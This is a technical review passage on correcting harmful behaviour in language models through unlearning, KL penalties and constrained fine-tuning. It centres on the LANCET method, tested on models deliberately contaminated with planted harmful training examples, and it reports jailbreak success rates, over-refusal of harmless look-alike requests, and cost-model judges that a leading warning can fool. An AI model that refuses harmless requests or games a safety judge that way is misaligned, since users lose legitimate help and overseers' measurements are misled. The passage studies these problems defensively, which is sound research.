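### Where the freed probability goes

Lowering the probability of a harmful response raises the probability of other responses. A loss that only suppresses the harmful response does not control which ones become more likely, even if it fades at the right time.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 60% of the time, a paraphrase of it 30% of the time and a refusal 10% of the time. If the first answer is removed and the other two keep their proportions, the paraphrase rises to 75% and the refusal to 25%. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) derives this rule for single tokens: when a token with probability $p_t$ is removed, a synonym's probability rises from $p_s$ to $p_s / (1 - p_t)$. The squeezing effect gives the paraphrase an even larger share of the probability that the harmful answer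 loses. One gradient-ascent step with $\eta = 1$ would lower the harmful answer to 44%, but the paraphrase would gain 14 percentage points and the refusal only 2.

*ReLearn* (2025) describes a two-stage "probability seesaw" that occurs with both gradient ascent and NPO. First, the model's second most likely answer becomes the most likely, and it may be just as sensitive as the original. If training continues, it suppresses the other likely answers too, and the probability spreads over random tokens. The first stage doesn't occur if the model had only one likely answer to begin with. The model may therefore paraphrase the original answer if training stops too early, or produce nonsense if it stops too late.

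Li, Wang and colleagues measured the first stage on TOFU. They sampled many answers from the original model and found that the most likely ones were also the closest in meaning to the answer the model was supposed to forget. Both gradient ascent and NPO made these answers more likely at first. Gradient ascent later destroyed them along with everything else, while NPO kept them. Before NPO, one model said an author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience"; afterwards it said "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, so the correction had worked by that measure, even though the model still gave much of the same information.

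The proposed remedy is to suppress the neighbours as well. One version spreads the penalty over the model's most likely tokens at each position. The other version samples confident answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. The gains were modest. In the test of forgetting 1% of the authors, sampling raised Llama 3.2 1B's combined score for forgetting and utility from 0.53 with NPO to 0.57, compared with 0.61 for a retrained model. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it raised the score from 0.44 to 0.49, still far below the retrained model's 0.62.

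Adding a model's confident answers to the forget set needs care when the target is a behaviour. In TOFU, any confident answer about a forgotten author is suspect. But a model that answers harmful requests half the time will also produce confident refusals, and adding those refusals to the forget set would train it not to refuse. Someone would have to filter them out first, perhaps with a cost model.

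DPO-style pairs don't fully solve the problem, because the rejected response still gets a negative gradient. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* uses the squeezing effect to explain why running DPO for too long makes even the preferred responses less likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also treats the rejected half of DPO as an SFT step with a negative learning rate.

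LANCET also makes good responses more likely, so it isn't pure suppression. But if the good response in a pair answers a different prompt, it doesn't compete with the harmful one for probability. For example, a pair might contain advice on getting away with a crime and a refusal to help frame someone. Suppressing the advice frees probability for other responses to the first prompt, while the refusal becomes more likely on the second. Training on the refusal helps with the first prompt only if the model generalises from one prompt to the other.

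Other methods specify what the model should output instead. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) trains the model towards a target distribution in which the unwanted token has zero probability and the other plausible tokens share the remainder. The target has to come from the original model, because updating it during training tended to make the output collapse onto the most frequent token. This method suits copyrighted code, where almost any working alternative will do, but it suits harmful requests less well because the next most plausible token may begin another harmful answer. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) combines gradient ascent with training on safe answers, so that some of the freed probability goes to responses chosen in advance.

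## Holding the rest of the model in place

The weights that produce a harmful response also help to produce every other answer, so suppressing it can damage unrelated abilities. Developers have several ways to limit the damage:

| Method | What it keeps stable | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of ordinary data | The model's ability to produce chosen responses | Abilities that the chosen data doesn't use |
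| KL penalty | All the output probabilities on chosen prompts | Prompts unlike the chosen ones |
| Weight penalty | The parameters as a whole | Small movements with large effects |
| Limit on tokens | Ordinary words inside the harmful responses | Side effects on other prompts |
| Limit on directions | The parts of the weights that seem to matter most | Abilities that depend on the parts left free |

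### Replay and KL penalties

Replay mixes ordinary examples into the correction and trains on them with the SFT loss. A KL penalty instead makes the corrected model reproduce the original model's probabilities. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, point out that the two have the same average gradient when the original model wrote the replayed text:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

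The KL penalty is less noisy than SFT because it uses the original model's whole distribution over the next token, while SFT treats one sampled token as the only right answer.

The choice between a KL penalty and plain replay matters more when the text was not written by the model itself. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and tested it on science and general knowledge. A KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether they computed it on the model's own text or on the public training data of OLMo 3. Plain replay of the OLMo 3 data caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model had to learn a second new distribution.

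Self-generated text is convenient for a developer who no longer has the training data, but it needs filtering first. The original model still has the harmful behaviour, so using some of its responses in the correction would preserve that behaviour.

A KL penalty may protect little beyond the prompts on which the developer computes it. In *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), Chavan, Sareen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on financial questions and penalised divergence only on the responses to those questions. Without a penalty, the model's average on five general benchmarks fell from 78.0 to 23.6. With penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, it fell to 23.2, 21.3 and 10.6. The choice of prompts may not fully explain this result, because they also averaged the divergence over the new model's distribution, whereas Marek and colleagues averaged it over the original's.

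In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) had more success with a penalty computed on the fine-tuning prompts. At some penalty strengths, Qwen models still learned the new task and forgot much less, but the full method also replays text from an open web corpus. For a correction, it seems safest to compute the penalty on the kinds of prompt the model must still handle well. Wu and Zhou suppress only selected tokens but still add a KL penalty on retained data.

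These protections require fairly modest resources. Riemer and colleagues estimate that a KL penalty increases the computation for full fine-tuning by half, and that replaying one example for every training example doubles it. With LoRA, the penalty needs no second copy of the model in memory. Replay may help with the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that replay let small models use the target data up to 1.87 times as efficiently.

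*RL's Razor* (2025) presents KL divergence on the new task as a reliable predictor of forgetting, but later evidence is mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested this on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Divergence on the training data correlated moderately with forgetting for one dataset, but for a biomedical dataset its correlation with lost instruction-following was often negative. Each correlation used only six models, so this evidence is weak. Even so, low divergence on the correction's own prompts doesn't remove the need to test utility directly.

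### LANCET's divergence term

LANCET combines the two ideas. It uses training examples, as replay does, but compares their probabilities with those under the original model. Zhang and colleagues start from the Bregman divergence in the PBRF. Let $p$ be the new probability of a response, $p_s$ the old one and $r = p/p_s$. The loss $-\log p$ has the derivative $-1/p$, so the new loss minus its straight-line extrapolation is

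$$D = -\log p + \log p_s + \frac{1}{p_s}(p - p_s) = r - \log r - 1$$

The final formula is correct, but the derivation in the paper's appendix drops the minus sign of the loss. Its intermediate lines would lead to $\log r - r + 1$, which is never positive and so would reward change.

| $r$ (new probability over old) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r - \log r - 1$ | 1.40 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.31 | 6.70 |

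The penalty is zero only when the probability stays the same, and it is almost five times as large for a tenfold rise as for a tenfold fall. Its gradient is $(r - 1)\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is close to the gradient of the SFT loss when a response has become very rare. As a response becomes more likely, the factor $r - 1$ grows without limit and pushes the probability back down more strongly.

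The asymmetry can be extreme for long responses, because the printed formula uses the probability of the whole response. If every token in a 200-token answer becomes 2% more likely, $r$ is about 52 and the penalty is 47.5, whereas the penalty is only 3.1 if every token becomes 2% less likely. This is odd for a term meant to prevent forgetting, since the penalty is larger when a retained answer becomes more likely. Computing the penalty token by token would avoid such large values.

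When the responses come from the original model, the average penalty is exactly a KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\,r - \log r - 1\,] = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log r] - 1 = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The sum is the total probability under the corrected model, which is 1, so it cancels the −1. This leaves the average of $-\log r$, which is the KL divergence from the original model to the corrected one.

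LANCET uses training examples instead of samples from the original model, so the average of $r$ may not be 1 and the result is no longer a KL divergence. The term still penalises any change in the probability of the training response, but it can miss changes in the probabilities of other responses. Suppose the original model gives the training response 10% of the time and another good answer 90% of the time. Suppose a correction then leaves the first at 10%, cuts the second to 10% and assigns the remaining 80% to nonsense. LANCET's term is zero, while the KL divergence is about 1.98.

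The proximal Bregman objective of Bae and colleagues doesn't have this gap. It measures the divergence as a function of the logits, so the training label cancels out, leaving the full KL divergence over the next token. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the probability of the training response as the output, so the label remains. Anyone reimplementing LANCET could use the logit version with the same forward pass through the original model.

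Zhang and colleagues use the term for examples with influence scores near zero. A score of zero means the example's gradient is at right angles to the curvature-adjusted query gradient. A small step in that adjusted direction can therefore make the bad output less likely without changing the loss on the example. Preserving highly influential examples would work against the correction.

This holds only for small steps near the original model, and it depends on which examples are in the retain set. In the main experiment, the shortlists miss at least about half of the unsafe examples. If LANCET treats all training examples outside the shortlists as uninfluential, as the formula suggests, each retention batch of 24 would contain an average of 0.5 to 1 unsafe examples. The divergence term would then preserve some of the behaviour the correction is meant to remove.

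### Limiting how the weights move

LANCET's remaining term, the proximity penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$, penalises changes to all parameters equally, however much each affects the outputs. A KL penalty weights changes by their effect on the outputs. For a small change $\Delta$ in the parameters, the divergence is approximately $\frac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the outputs are to each parameter.

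If two parameters have sensitivities of 4 and 1, moving the first by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.02, while moving the second by the same amount raises it by 0.005. A proximity penalty is the same for both changes, so it is a crude way to protect utility, though it can help stabilise training.

*Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) compared five objectives for teaching an image style to a model that handles text and images. A weight penalty reduced the weight change from about 1.6% to 0.6% but preserved abilities outside the training no better than the other objectives did. A KL penalty left the size of the change almost the same, and the model learned the style best with it. Each result comes from one run, but together they suggest that the direction of a change matters more than its size.

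Chavan and colleagues limit the direction explicitly. A weight matrix can be split into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix responds to them. Their method, Subspace Tuning, freezes the strongest 99% of these pairs and allows changes only in the rest. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ hold the frozen output and input directions, the method replaces each proposed weight change $\Delta W$ with

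$$(\mathbf{I} - UU^\top)\, \Delta W\, (\mathbf{I} - VV^\top)$$

When Qwen3-8B was trained separately on science, finance, pathology and medicine, ordinary SFT lowered its average general score from 81.0 to 37.6, whereas Subspace Tuning lowered it only to 79.6. Accuracy on the new subjects averaged about 76% with both methods. These are strong results for learning new subjects, but Subspace Tuning might struggle to remove a harmful behaviour that depends on the directions it freezes.

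The limit can fail if the method applies it before the optimiser computes its step. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients, which changes the direction of the overall update. In a small test, Chavan and colleagues removed the protected directions from the gradient before Adam used it, and 69% of the weight change was still in those directions. When they applied the limit to Adam's finished step instead, none of the change was in those directions.

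### Dual-constrained erasure

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, limit changes parameter by parameter while training against harmful responses. They multiply the gradient $g$ of the forgetting objective by two masks:

$$g_{\mathrm{safe}} = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha f} \odot \frac{1}{1 + \beta h} \odot g$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $f$ is a parameter's rescaled Fisher information on retained data. The first mask therefore slows changes to parameters that matter for ordinary behaviour. The second mask uses the product $\theta \odot \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which estimates how much each parameter currently promotes the harmful response. The value of $h$ is 1 where this product is zero or negative, and 0 otherwise.

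The second mask is meant to stop training from creating new suppressors that only hide a behaviour. Li, Li and colleagues argue that ordinary unlearning often leaves intact the parameters that promote the harmful response and adjusts others to counteract them. With their chosen $\beta = 20$, a parameter that doesn't promote the response receives 1/21 of its usual gradient.

The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which use role play or other tricks to get around a model's refusals. A language-model judge scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Among the rival methods, CKU did best on the first three measures and CIR on perplexity.

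| | Refusal rate | Harmfulness | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6% | 2.19 | 66.6% | 10.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 86.9% | 1.74 | 63.4% | 17.8 |
| CKU | 93.5% | 1.20 | 65.7% | 14.7 |
| CIR | 93.0% | 1.22 | 65.5% | 10.9 |
| Both masks | 93.9% | 1.16 | 65.8% | 10.7 |

The masks clearly improve on gradient ascent, but they only slightly outperform the best competing method on each measure. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B, removing the Fisher mask lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.3% to 55.7%. Removing the other mask barely changed accuracy, which fits its different purpose of making the correction last.

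Li, Li and colleagues' results are hard to interpret for two reasons. They count a response as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "However" and "It's important to", so a full answer with a caveat could count. They also don't test whether the corrected model refuses harmless requests. Implementations that use Adam should apply the masks to the final update rather than the gradient, because Adam divides by a running measure of each parameter's gradient size, which largely cancels any fixed scaling of the gradient.

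### How much change is damage?

All these methods treat the original model as the standard, even though some changes to it are useful. This is a particular problem when developers train a model to resist relearning. They simulate further training, suppress any forgotten answers that reappear, and keep the rest of the model close to its earlier behaviour. Keeping it close also penalises anything useful the model learned from the simulated training.

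Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, propose giving the reference model the same update. Their method, Update-Matched Unlearning, starts from a model $\theta_0$ that has already been through unlearning and works in rounds:

1. Copy the current model and train the copy for 20 steps on the forgotten answers. Record the weight change $\Delta$ after 5, 10 and 20 steps.
2. Add each recorded change to the current model $\theta$ and also to the frozen reference $\theta_0$.
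3. Train the current model so that, with the change added, it still doesn't give the forgotten answers but otherwise matches the updated reference on retained data.

For one recorded change, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}(\theta + \Delta) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0 + \Delta} \,\|\, \pi_{\theta + \Delta}\big)$$

Suppose the update raises the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question from 60% to 70% in the reference and to 69% in the protected model. Comparing the protected model with the old reference would pull its 69% back towards 60%. The matched comparison pulls it towards 70%, because only the one-point gap counts as damage.

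Finally, Li, Tao and colleagues briefly fine-tune each of the last five checkpoints on news classification and release the one that learns best. They tested the method with two models of three to four billion parameters, using data about invented authors and real people. Adding it to three existing unlearning methods reduced the recovery of forgotten answers, after retraining on a tenth of them, by an average of 28.8 percentage points. Accuracy on newly learned tasks rose by 3.5 points. The reduction in recovered answers was only three to four points with NPO, which already resisted relearning well.

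These experiments concern facts rather than harmful behaviour, but the point applies to other corrections too. If a correction is meant to make a model more careful with medical questions, penalising every change in the probabilities of its medical answers will also penalise part of the intended improvement.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

A safety correction is especially likely to spread to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured this spread in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They sampled 64 responses from a model to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, kept the prompts to which it sometimes responded unsafely, and trained it on its own safe responses to half of them. In a second version, they added an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, each paired with a helpful answer. The ranges in the table cover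 two ways of choosing the harmful prompts and, in the third column, two test sets.

| | Successful jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless look-alikes | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Safety training only | 2–3% | 74–84% | 32–36% |
| With look-alikes mixed in | 5–8% | 30–51% | 14–17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 20.1% | 14–22% | 5.1% |
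| Safety training only | 1% | 90–94% | 44–55% |
| With look-alikes mixed in | 3–7% | 52–72% | 14–19% |

Mixing in look-alikes undid much of the damage, but both models still refused harmless requests far more often than before. The safety data caused this rather than fine-tuning in general, since the same amount of training on ordinary prompts raised refusals of look-alikes by at most ten points. *DualOptim+* (2026) used unlearning methods for safety alignment, and its models refused 28% to 30% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

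Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace refusals of harmless requests to the harmless parts of harmful training prompts. A request for help stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet also mentions filing cabinets and asks for steps, and training links those features to refusal too. They rewrote their harmful training prompts as harmless ones, for example by asking how to open the cabinet legally. After training on refusals alone, a Llama 3 model that had rarely refused anything refused every rewritten prompt. Giving 80% of the loss weight to harmless data lowered the refusal rate only to 71%.

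The type of harmless data mattered more than the amount. The model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems when the harmless data was about 22,000 general instructions, but only 1% when it was 248 of the rewritten prompts. The success rate of attacks rose from at most 1.4% to between 2% and 8%, depending on the test. The model still refused 59% of the harmless prompts in a test designed to provoke needless refusals, up from 17% before training.

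This suggests a weakness in LANCET's choice of retained examples. A helpful answer to a harmless question about crime may well have a positive influence score on a query about getting away with a crime, because it encourages the model to comply. LANCET would then be more likely to suppress that answer than to preserve it. Adding harmless examples that resemble harmful ones to the retain set, regardless of their scores, would be a sensible precaution.

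### Measuring the trade-off

With any correction method, training harder can remove more of the harmful behaviour, but it usually reduces utility. Comparing two methods at one setting each may therefore show only that one was applied more gently. It is fairer to run each method at several strengths and plot the remaining harm against the utility lost. One method is clearly better if it keeps more utility at every level of remaining harm.

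Li, Tao and colleagues varied the weight $\lambda$ of their retention term in this way. The table shows how closely a Llama model's answers matched the forgotten answers after harmful retraining, and how accurately the model classified news after being trained to do so.

| $\lambda$ | Forgotten answers, old reference | New task, old reference | Forgotten answers, matched reference | New task, matched reference |
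|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.1 | 81.4% | 42.9 | 82.6% |
| 0.3 | 31.1 | 80.3% | 30.1 | 83.7% |
| 1 | 23.9 | 78.9% | 25.0 | 85.2% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 74.4% | 11.3 | 84.6% |

At $\lambda = 1$, the comparison is ambiguous, because the old reference gives slightly less relearning and the matched one gives better learning. Comparing them across the full range of $\lambda$ shows that the matched reference is better, because at $\lambda = 3$ it does better on both measures than the old reference does at $\lambda = 1$.

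Without such a curve, we can't tell whether one of two methods tested by Gupta and colleagues is better or whether they are different points on the same curve. On the 8B model, training on the hardest prompts and look-alikes left 5.1% of jailbreaks successful and 49% of harmless look-alikes refused in one test. Replacing the hardest prompts with random ones raised the share of successful jailbreaks to 7.9% but lowered the share of look-alikes refused to 30%.

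A single measure of utility can miss serious damage. When Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science, its score on school maths fell only from 94.8 to 93.9, but its coding score fell from 91.5 to 36.6 and its score for following precise instructions fell from 85.6 to 46.2. Tests of knowledge and perplexity can also miss needless refusals or a loss of attention to information in the prompt.

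The trade-off also depends on the model. Marek and colleagues found that a small model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without losing English, while one trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Removing a single behaviour probably takes much less capacity than learning a language, but a trade-off curve measured on a lightly trained research model may still underestimate the loss in a heavily trained commercial one.

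## What the LANCET experiments showed

Zhang and colleagues tested LANCET on models they had contaminated themselves. They knew which training examples were harmful, so they could retrain without them and compare each corrected model with the retrained one. On unseen prompts, LANCET left the models less harmful than any rival method that kept them usable, and in four of five tests the corrected model's harmfulness score was within 0.01 of the retrained model's. But the models were small, most of the results came from automatic scoring, and LANCET's largest lead over its rivals came from a test with only 91 prompts.

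### Design

The training data came from three public datasets of conversations, with known harmful examples mixed into safe ones:

| | Safe examples | Harmful examples | Harmful share | Influence queries | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 39,819 | 1,890 | 4.5% | 92 | 91 |
| BeaverTails | 11,604 | 1,350 | 10.4% | 135 | 1,000 |
| Anthropic-HH | 43,724 | 1,000 | 2.2% | 100 | 2,000 |

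To get a varied set of harmful examples, Zhang and colleagues grouped similar ones into clusters and took those nearest each cluster's centre. For Safe RLHF and BeaverTails, they did this separately for each category of harm. The AAAI version of their paper lists 1,400 harmful examples and 140 queries for BeaverTails but reports the same scores. These larger numbers probably include duplicates that were later removed.

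The contaminated model was a pretrained model trained with two passes of SFT over the whole mixture. The retrained model started from the same pretrained weights but was trained only on the safe examples. The Safe RLHF test used Llama 3.1 8B, and the other two tests used OPT 2.7B and Llama 2 7B. None of these models went through preference training or reinforcement learning, so "aligned" here means only that SFT had turned them into assistants.

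To choose the influence queries, Zhang and colleagues had the contaminated model answer each candidate prompt three times, scored the answers with a cost model, and kept the prompts where contamination had raised harmfulness the most. They drew the candidates from the same clusters as the planted examples, so most queries were probably very similar to at least one of the examples the search had to find. A real developer would often have a harder search.

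The experiments compared LANCET with two groups of methods. The first group trained the contaminated model on corrected answers, using either SFT or DPO, and replayed ordinary data to preserve its utility. On Safe RLHF, GPT-4o wrote the corrected answers, although Zhang and colleagues call them human corrections. On Anthropic-HH, they were the replies that human raters had preferred in the original dataset. The second group was gradient ascent, the method of Yao and colleagues, PBO and PBU. All of these except PBU used shared words to choose what to forget.

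### Safe RLHF

The Safe RLHF test appears in the December 2024 preprint but not in the AAAI version. In the table, a cost model scores harmfulness and a reward model scores helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The figures are average scores, not the shares of harmful or helpful answers. The last column is the authors' own rating, from 1 to 7, of the answers to the influence queries.

| | Harmfulness, queries | Harmfulness, unseen | Helpfulness, queries | Helpfulness, unseen | Rating |
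|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated model | 0.784 | 0.723 | 0.512 | 0.474 | 3.12 |
| Retrained model | 0.608 | 0.630 | 0.402 | 0.449 | 4.70 |
| SFT on corrected answers | 0.657 | 0.727 | 0.409 | 0.478 | 4.12 |
| DPO on corrected answers | 0.622 | 0.717 | 0.405 | 0.481 | 4.64 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.157 | 0.104 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 1.41 |
| Yao and colleagues' method | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.404 | 0.434 | 3.53 |
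| PBO | 0.757 | 0.724 | 0.480 | 0.438 | 3.71 |
| PBU | 0.685 | 0.683 | 0.423 | 0.472 | 3.94 |
| LANCET | 0.616 | 0.587 | 0.479 | 0.510 | 5.82 |

DPO almost matched the retrained model on the influence queries but hardly changed the answers to unseen prompts. SFT didn't improve the answers to unseen prompts either. Both methods seem to have taught the model better answers only to particular questions. LANCET lowered harmfulness by 0.168 on the queries and by 0.136 on unseen prompts. Its effect may have carried over to unseen prompts because it trains on examples from across the dataset and not just on the observed failures, though Zhang and colleagues don't report how many corrected answers SFT and DPO had to learn from.

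Gradient ascent has by far the lowest harmfulness score, because the model's output was chaotic and the cost model scored it as low in harm. The method damaged the model, which had a helpfulness score of 0.035 and a rating of 1.41.

Each figure is an average over three runs. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, LANCET's lead over DPO and PBU on unseen prompts is about three standard errors, which is fairly good evidence from so few runs. The rise in helpfulness from 0.474 to 0.510 is about one standard error, and on the queries helpfulness fell from 0.512 to 0.479. The safest conclusion is that helpfulness on these prompts stayed about the same.

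### BeaverTails and Anthropic-HH

The other two datasets, BeaverTails and Anthropic-HH, have many more unseen prompts. Each cell gives harmfulness, then helpfulness, on those prompts. The best rival method is PBU on BeaverTails and DPO on Anthropic-HH.

| | BeaverTails, OPT 2.7B | BeaverTails, Llama 2 7B | Anthropic-HH, OPT 2.7B | Anthropic-HH, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated model | 0.326 / 0.634 | 0.391 / 0.710 | 0.708 / 0.738 | 0.597 / 0.710 |
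| Retrained model | 0.121 / 0.581 | 0.172 / 0.697 | 0.472 / 0.692 | 0.485 / 0.695 |
| Best rival | 0.158 / 0.562 | 0.194 / 0.664 | 0.521 / 0.669 | 0.532 / 0.694 |
| LANCET | 0.131 / 0.597 | 0.165 / 0.722 | 0.476 / 0.694 | 0.493 / 0.701 |

LANCET closed between 93% and 103% of the gap between the contaminated model and the retrained one. The best competing method closed 82% and 90% on the two models with BeaverTails, and 79% and 58% with Anthropic-HH. LANCET also kept slightly more helpfulness than the best competing method in all four cases. Most of the differences are no larger than the spread between runs, so the consistency across two datasets and two models is better evidence than any single difference.

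Zhang and colleagues describe the Anthropic-HH result as an average reduction in harmfulness of 16.8%, meaning a drop of 0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1. The relative reductions were 33% for OPT and 17% for Llama 2.

In the abstract listed with their preprint, Zhang and colleagues also say that LANCET can outperform methods that rely on collecting human preferences. Only the Anthropic-HH test bears on this, because it was the only one in which the corrected answers reflected people's choices. LANCET led DPO by 0.045 for OPT and 0.039 for Llama 2, with spreads between 0.03 and 0.09. This is weak support for the claim, and it also depends on the quality of the preferred replies, each of which was only the better of two and may have been poor.

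### Swapping each stage

On BeaverTails, Zhang and colleagues replaced the LinFAC search with EK-FAC, LANCET's correction with PBO's loss, or both. The table again gives harmfulness and then helpfulness on unseen prompts.

| Search | Correction | OPT 2.7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | PBO | 0.158 / 0.562 | 0.194 / 0.664 |
| EK-FAC | LANCET | 0.161 / 0.603 | 0.170 / 0.688 |
| LinFAC | PBO | 0.134 / 0.548 | 0.184 / 0.597 |
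| LinFAC | LANCET | 0.131 / 0.597 | 0.165 / 0.722 |

LANCET's correction helps mostly by preserving utility. Using it instead of PBO's correction raised helpfulness in every case, by 0.024 to 0.125. Harmfulness fell by at most 0.024 and once rose slightly. LinFAC reduced harmfulness a little for OPT, but for Llama 2 its effect on harmfulness was at most 0.010, far smaller than the spread between runs.

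Comparing PBO with PBU gives the best evidence that influence scores are useful, because the two differ only in how they choose the forget set. PBO uses shared words, while PBU uses EK-FAC influence scores. Harmfulness fell from 0.201 with PBO to 0.158 with PBU for OPT, and from 0.221 to 0.194 for Llama 2, an effect that a retrieval test can't measure.

Zhang and colleagues did not test LANCET without the divergence term, with equally weighted pairs instead of influence-weighted ones, or with harmful examples picked at random. A simpler method might therefore do just as well, such as one that picks the harmful examples with a safety classifier and uses an ordinary loss for the correction.

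### Safer than a retrained model

On Safe RLHF, LANCET's harmfulness score was 0.587, lower than the retrained model's 0.630. The retrained model never saw the planted examples, so completely removing their influence should give a score of about 0.630. LANCET's lower score is therefore an odd result for a method meant to remove the influence of harmful data, even though it looks like a success.

The difference of 0.043 may be due entirely to chance. It is about 1.4 standard errors, and on the other datasets LANCET scored between 0.007 below and 0.010 above the retrained model.

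If the difference is real, it could have come from the good examples. LANCET raises the probability of responses that inhibit the bad behaviour, while SFT on the safe data does not give those responses extra weight. In this respect, LANCET resembles model editing, which Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish from unlearning. Model editing replaces one behaviour with another and is judged by the model's new outputs.

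LANCET may also suppress harmfulness that the planted examples didn't cause. A score of 0.630 without any planted examples suggests that much of the measured harmfulness has another source, such as pretraining. Triantafillou and colleagues mention an earlier finding that a model made to forget the steps for theft may also forget how to make a bomb, perhaps because harmful answers have a lot in common. The same spillover could make LANCET's model safer than the retrained one. The other datasets don't clearly support this. On Anthropic-HH, the retrained models still scored 0.47 to 0.49 and LANCET did not improve on them, although those scores came from a different cost model.

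The choice of checkpoint may be a simpler explanation. Zhang and colleagues kept the LANCET checkpoint whose reward score minus cost score was highest on validation data. They do not describe doing this for the retrained model, and picking the best of many checkpoints could by itself produce a small lead.

The result can't show that LANCET removed the influence of the harmful data more thoroughly than retraining did, though this doesn't matter to a developer who just wants a safer assistant. Two models can have the same average harmfulness and still misbehave on different prompts. A test of removal would compare the two models' answers prompt by prompt and measure how far their probabilities differ.

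### Weaknesses in the scoring

The LANCET experiments used cost models to help choose the influence queries, select LANCET's checkpoint and score the final results. Suppose a cost model gives low harm scores to any answer that opens with a warning, even if dangerous instructions follow. Choosing checkpoints by its scores would favour models that add such warnings, and the final scores would then show an improvement. Scoring the final answers with a different judge would reduce this risk. Zhang and colleagues describe choosing checkpoints by cost-model scores only for LANCET and PBU, so some of the other methods may have been at a disadvantage.

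Choosing checkpoints by reward minus cost can also favour a model that produces gibberish, because such a model loses helpfulness but gains at least as much in apparent safety. A combined score that Zhang and colleagues report for Safe RLHF has the same problem. For almost every method, the score equals harmfulness minus helpfulness on the queries, plus the same difference on unseen prompts, and lower is better. The contaminated model gets (0.784 − 0.512) + (0.723 − 0.474) = 0.521, and LANCET gets 0.214. The table prints 1.691 for gradient ascent, but the same sum gives 0.191, which would rank the ruined model first.

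The authors rated the answers themselves and do not say that they hid which method had produced each one, so the human ratings are not an independent check. On Safe RLHF they rated LANCET 1.12 points above the retrained model, although the two had almost the same harmfulness on those queries (0.616 and 0.608) and LANCET's advantage in helpfulness was only 0.077. In the AAAI version, Zhang and colleagues also gave LANCET the highest rating in all four tests, between 0.26 and 0.80 points above the retrained model. The ratings cover coherence, informativeness and relevance, and only on the influence queries, so they provide little evidence about safety on new prompts.

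The tests of utility were also narrow. On Safe RLHF and BeaverTails, the reward model scored answers to prompts that tend to draw out harmful replies. The reward model may reward compliance with such prompts, which would explain why the contaminated model scored higher on helpfulness than the retrained one in all five tests. On Anthropic-HH, half of the unseen prompts seem to have been ordinary requests, so that helpfulness score is more informative. Zhang and colleagues also measured perplexity and the variety of the model's wording, and LANCET changed both only slightly. They did not test reasoning, coding or factual knowledge, or check whether the corrected models refused harmless requests.

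### Limits of the prompts, models and data

Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that LANCET generalises better than all baselines "under out-of-distribution harmful prompts". The test prompts were unseen, but they came from the same datasets as the training data and did not differ in kind, as jailbreaks or requests in another language would. Only the Safe RLHF test compared LANCET with every baseline. The BeaverTails test included only the unlearning methods, and the Anthropic-HH test included only SFT and DPO.

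The Safe RLHF test used 91 unseen prompts. If the harmfulness of single answers had a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 91 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.03, and repeating the training with new random seeds would not measure this uncertainty. Because the 92 queries and 91 unseen prompts are nearly equal in number, they may be halves of one pool, in which case the unseen prompts would closely resemble the queries.

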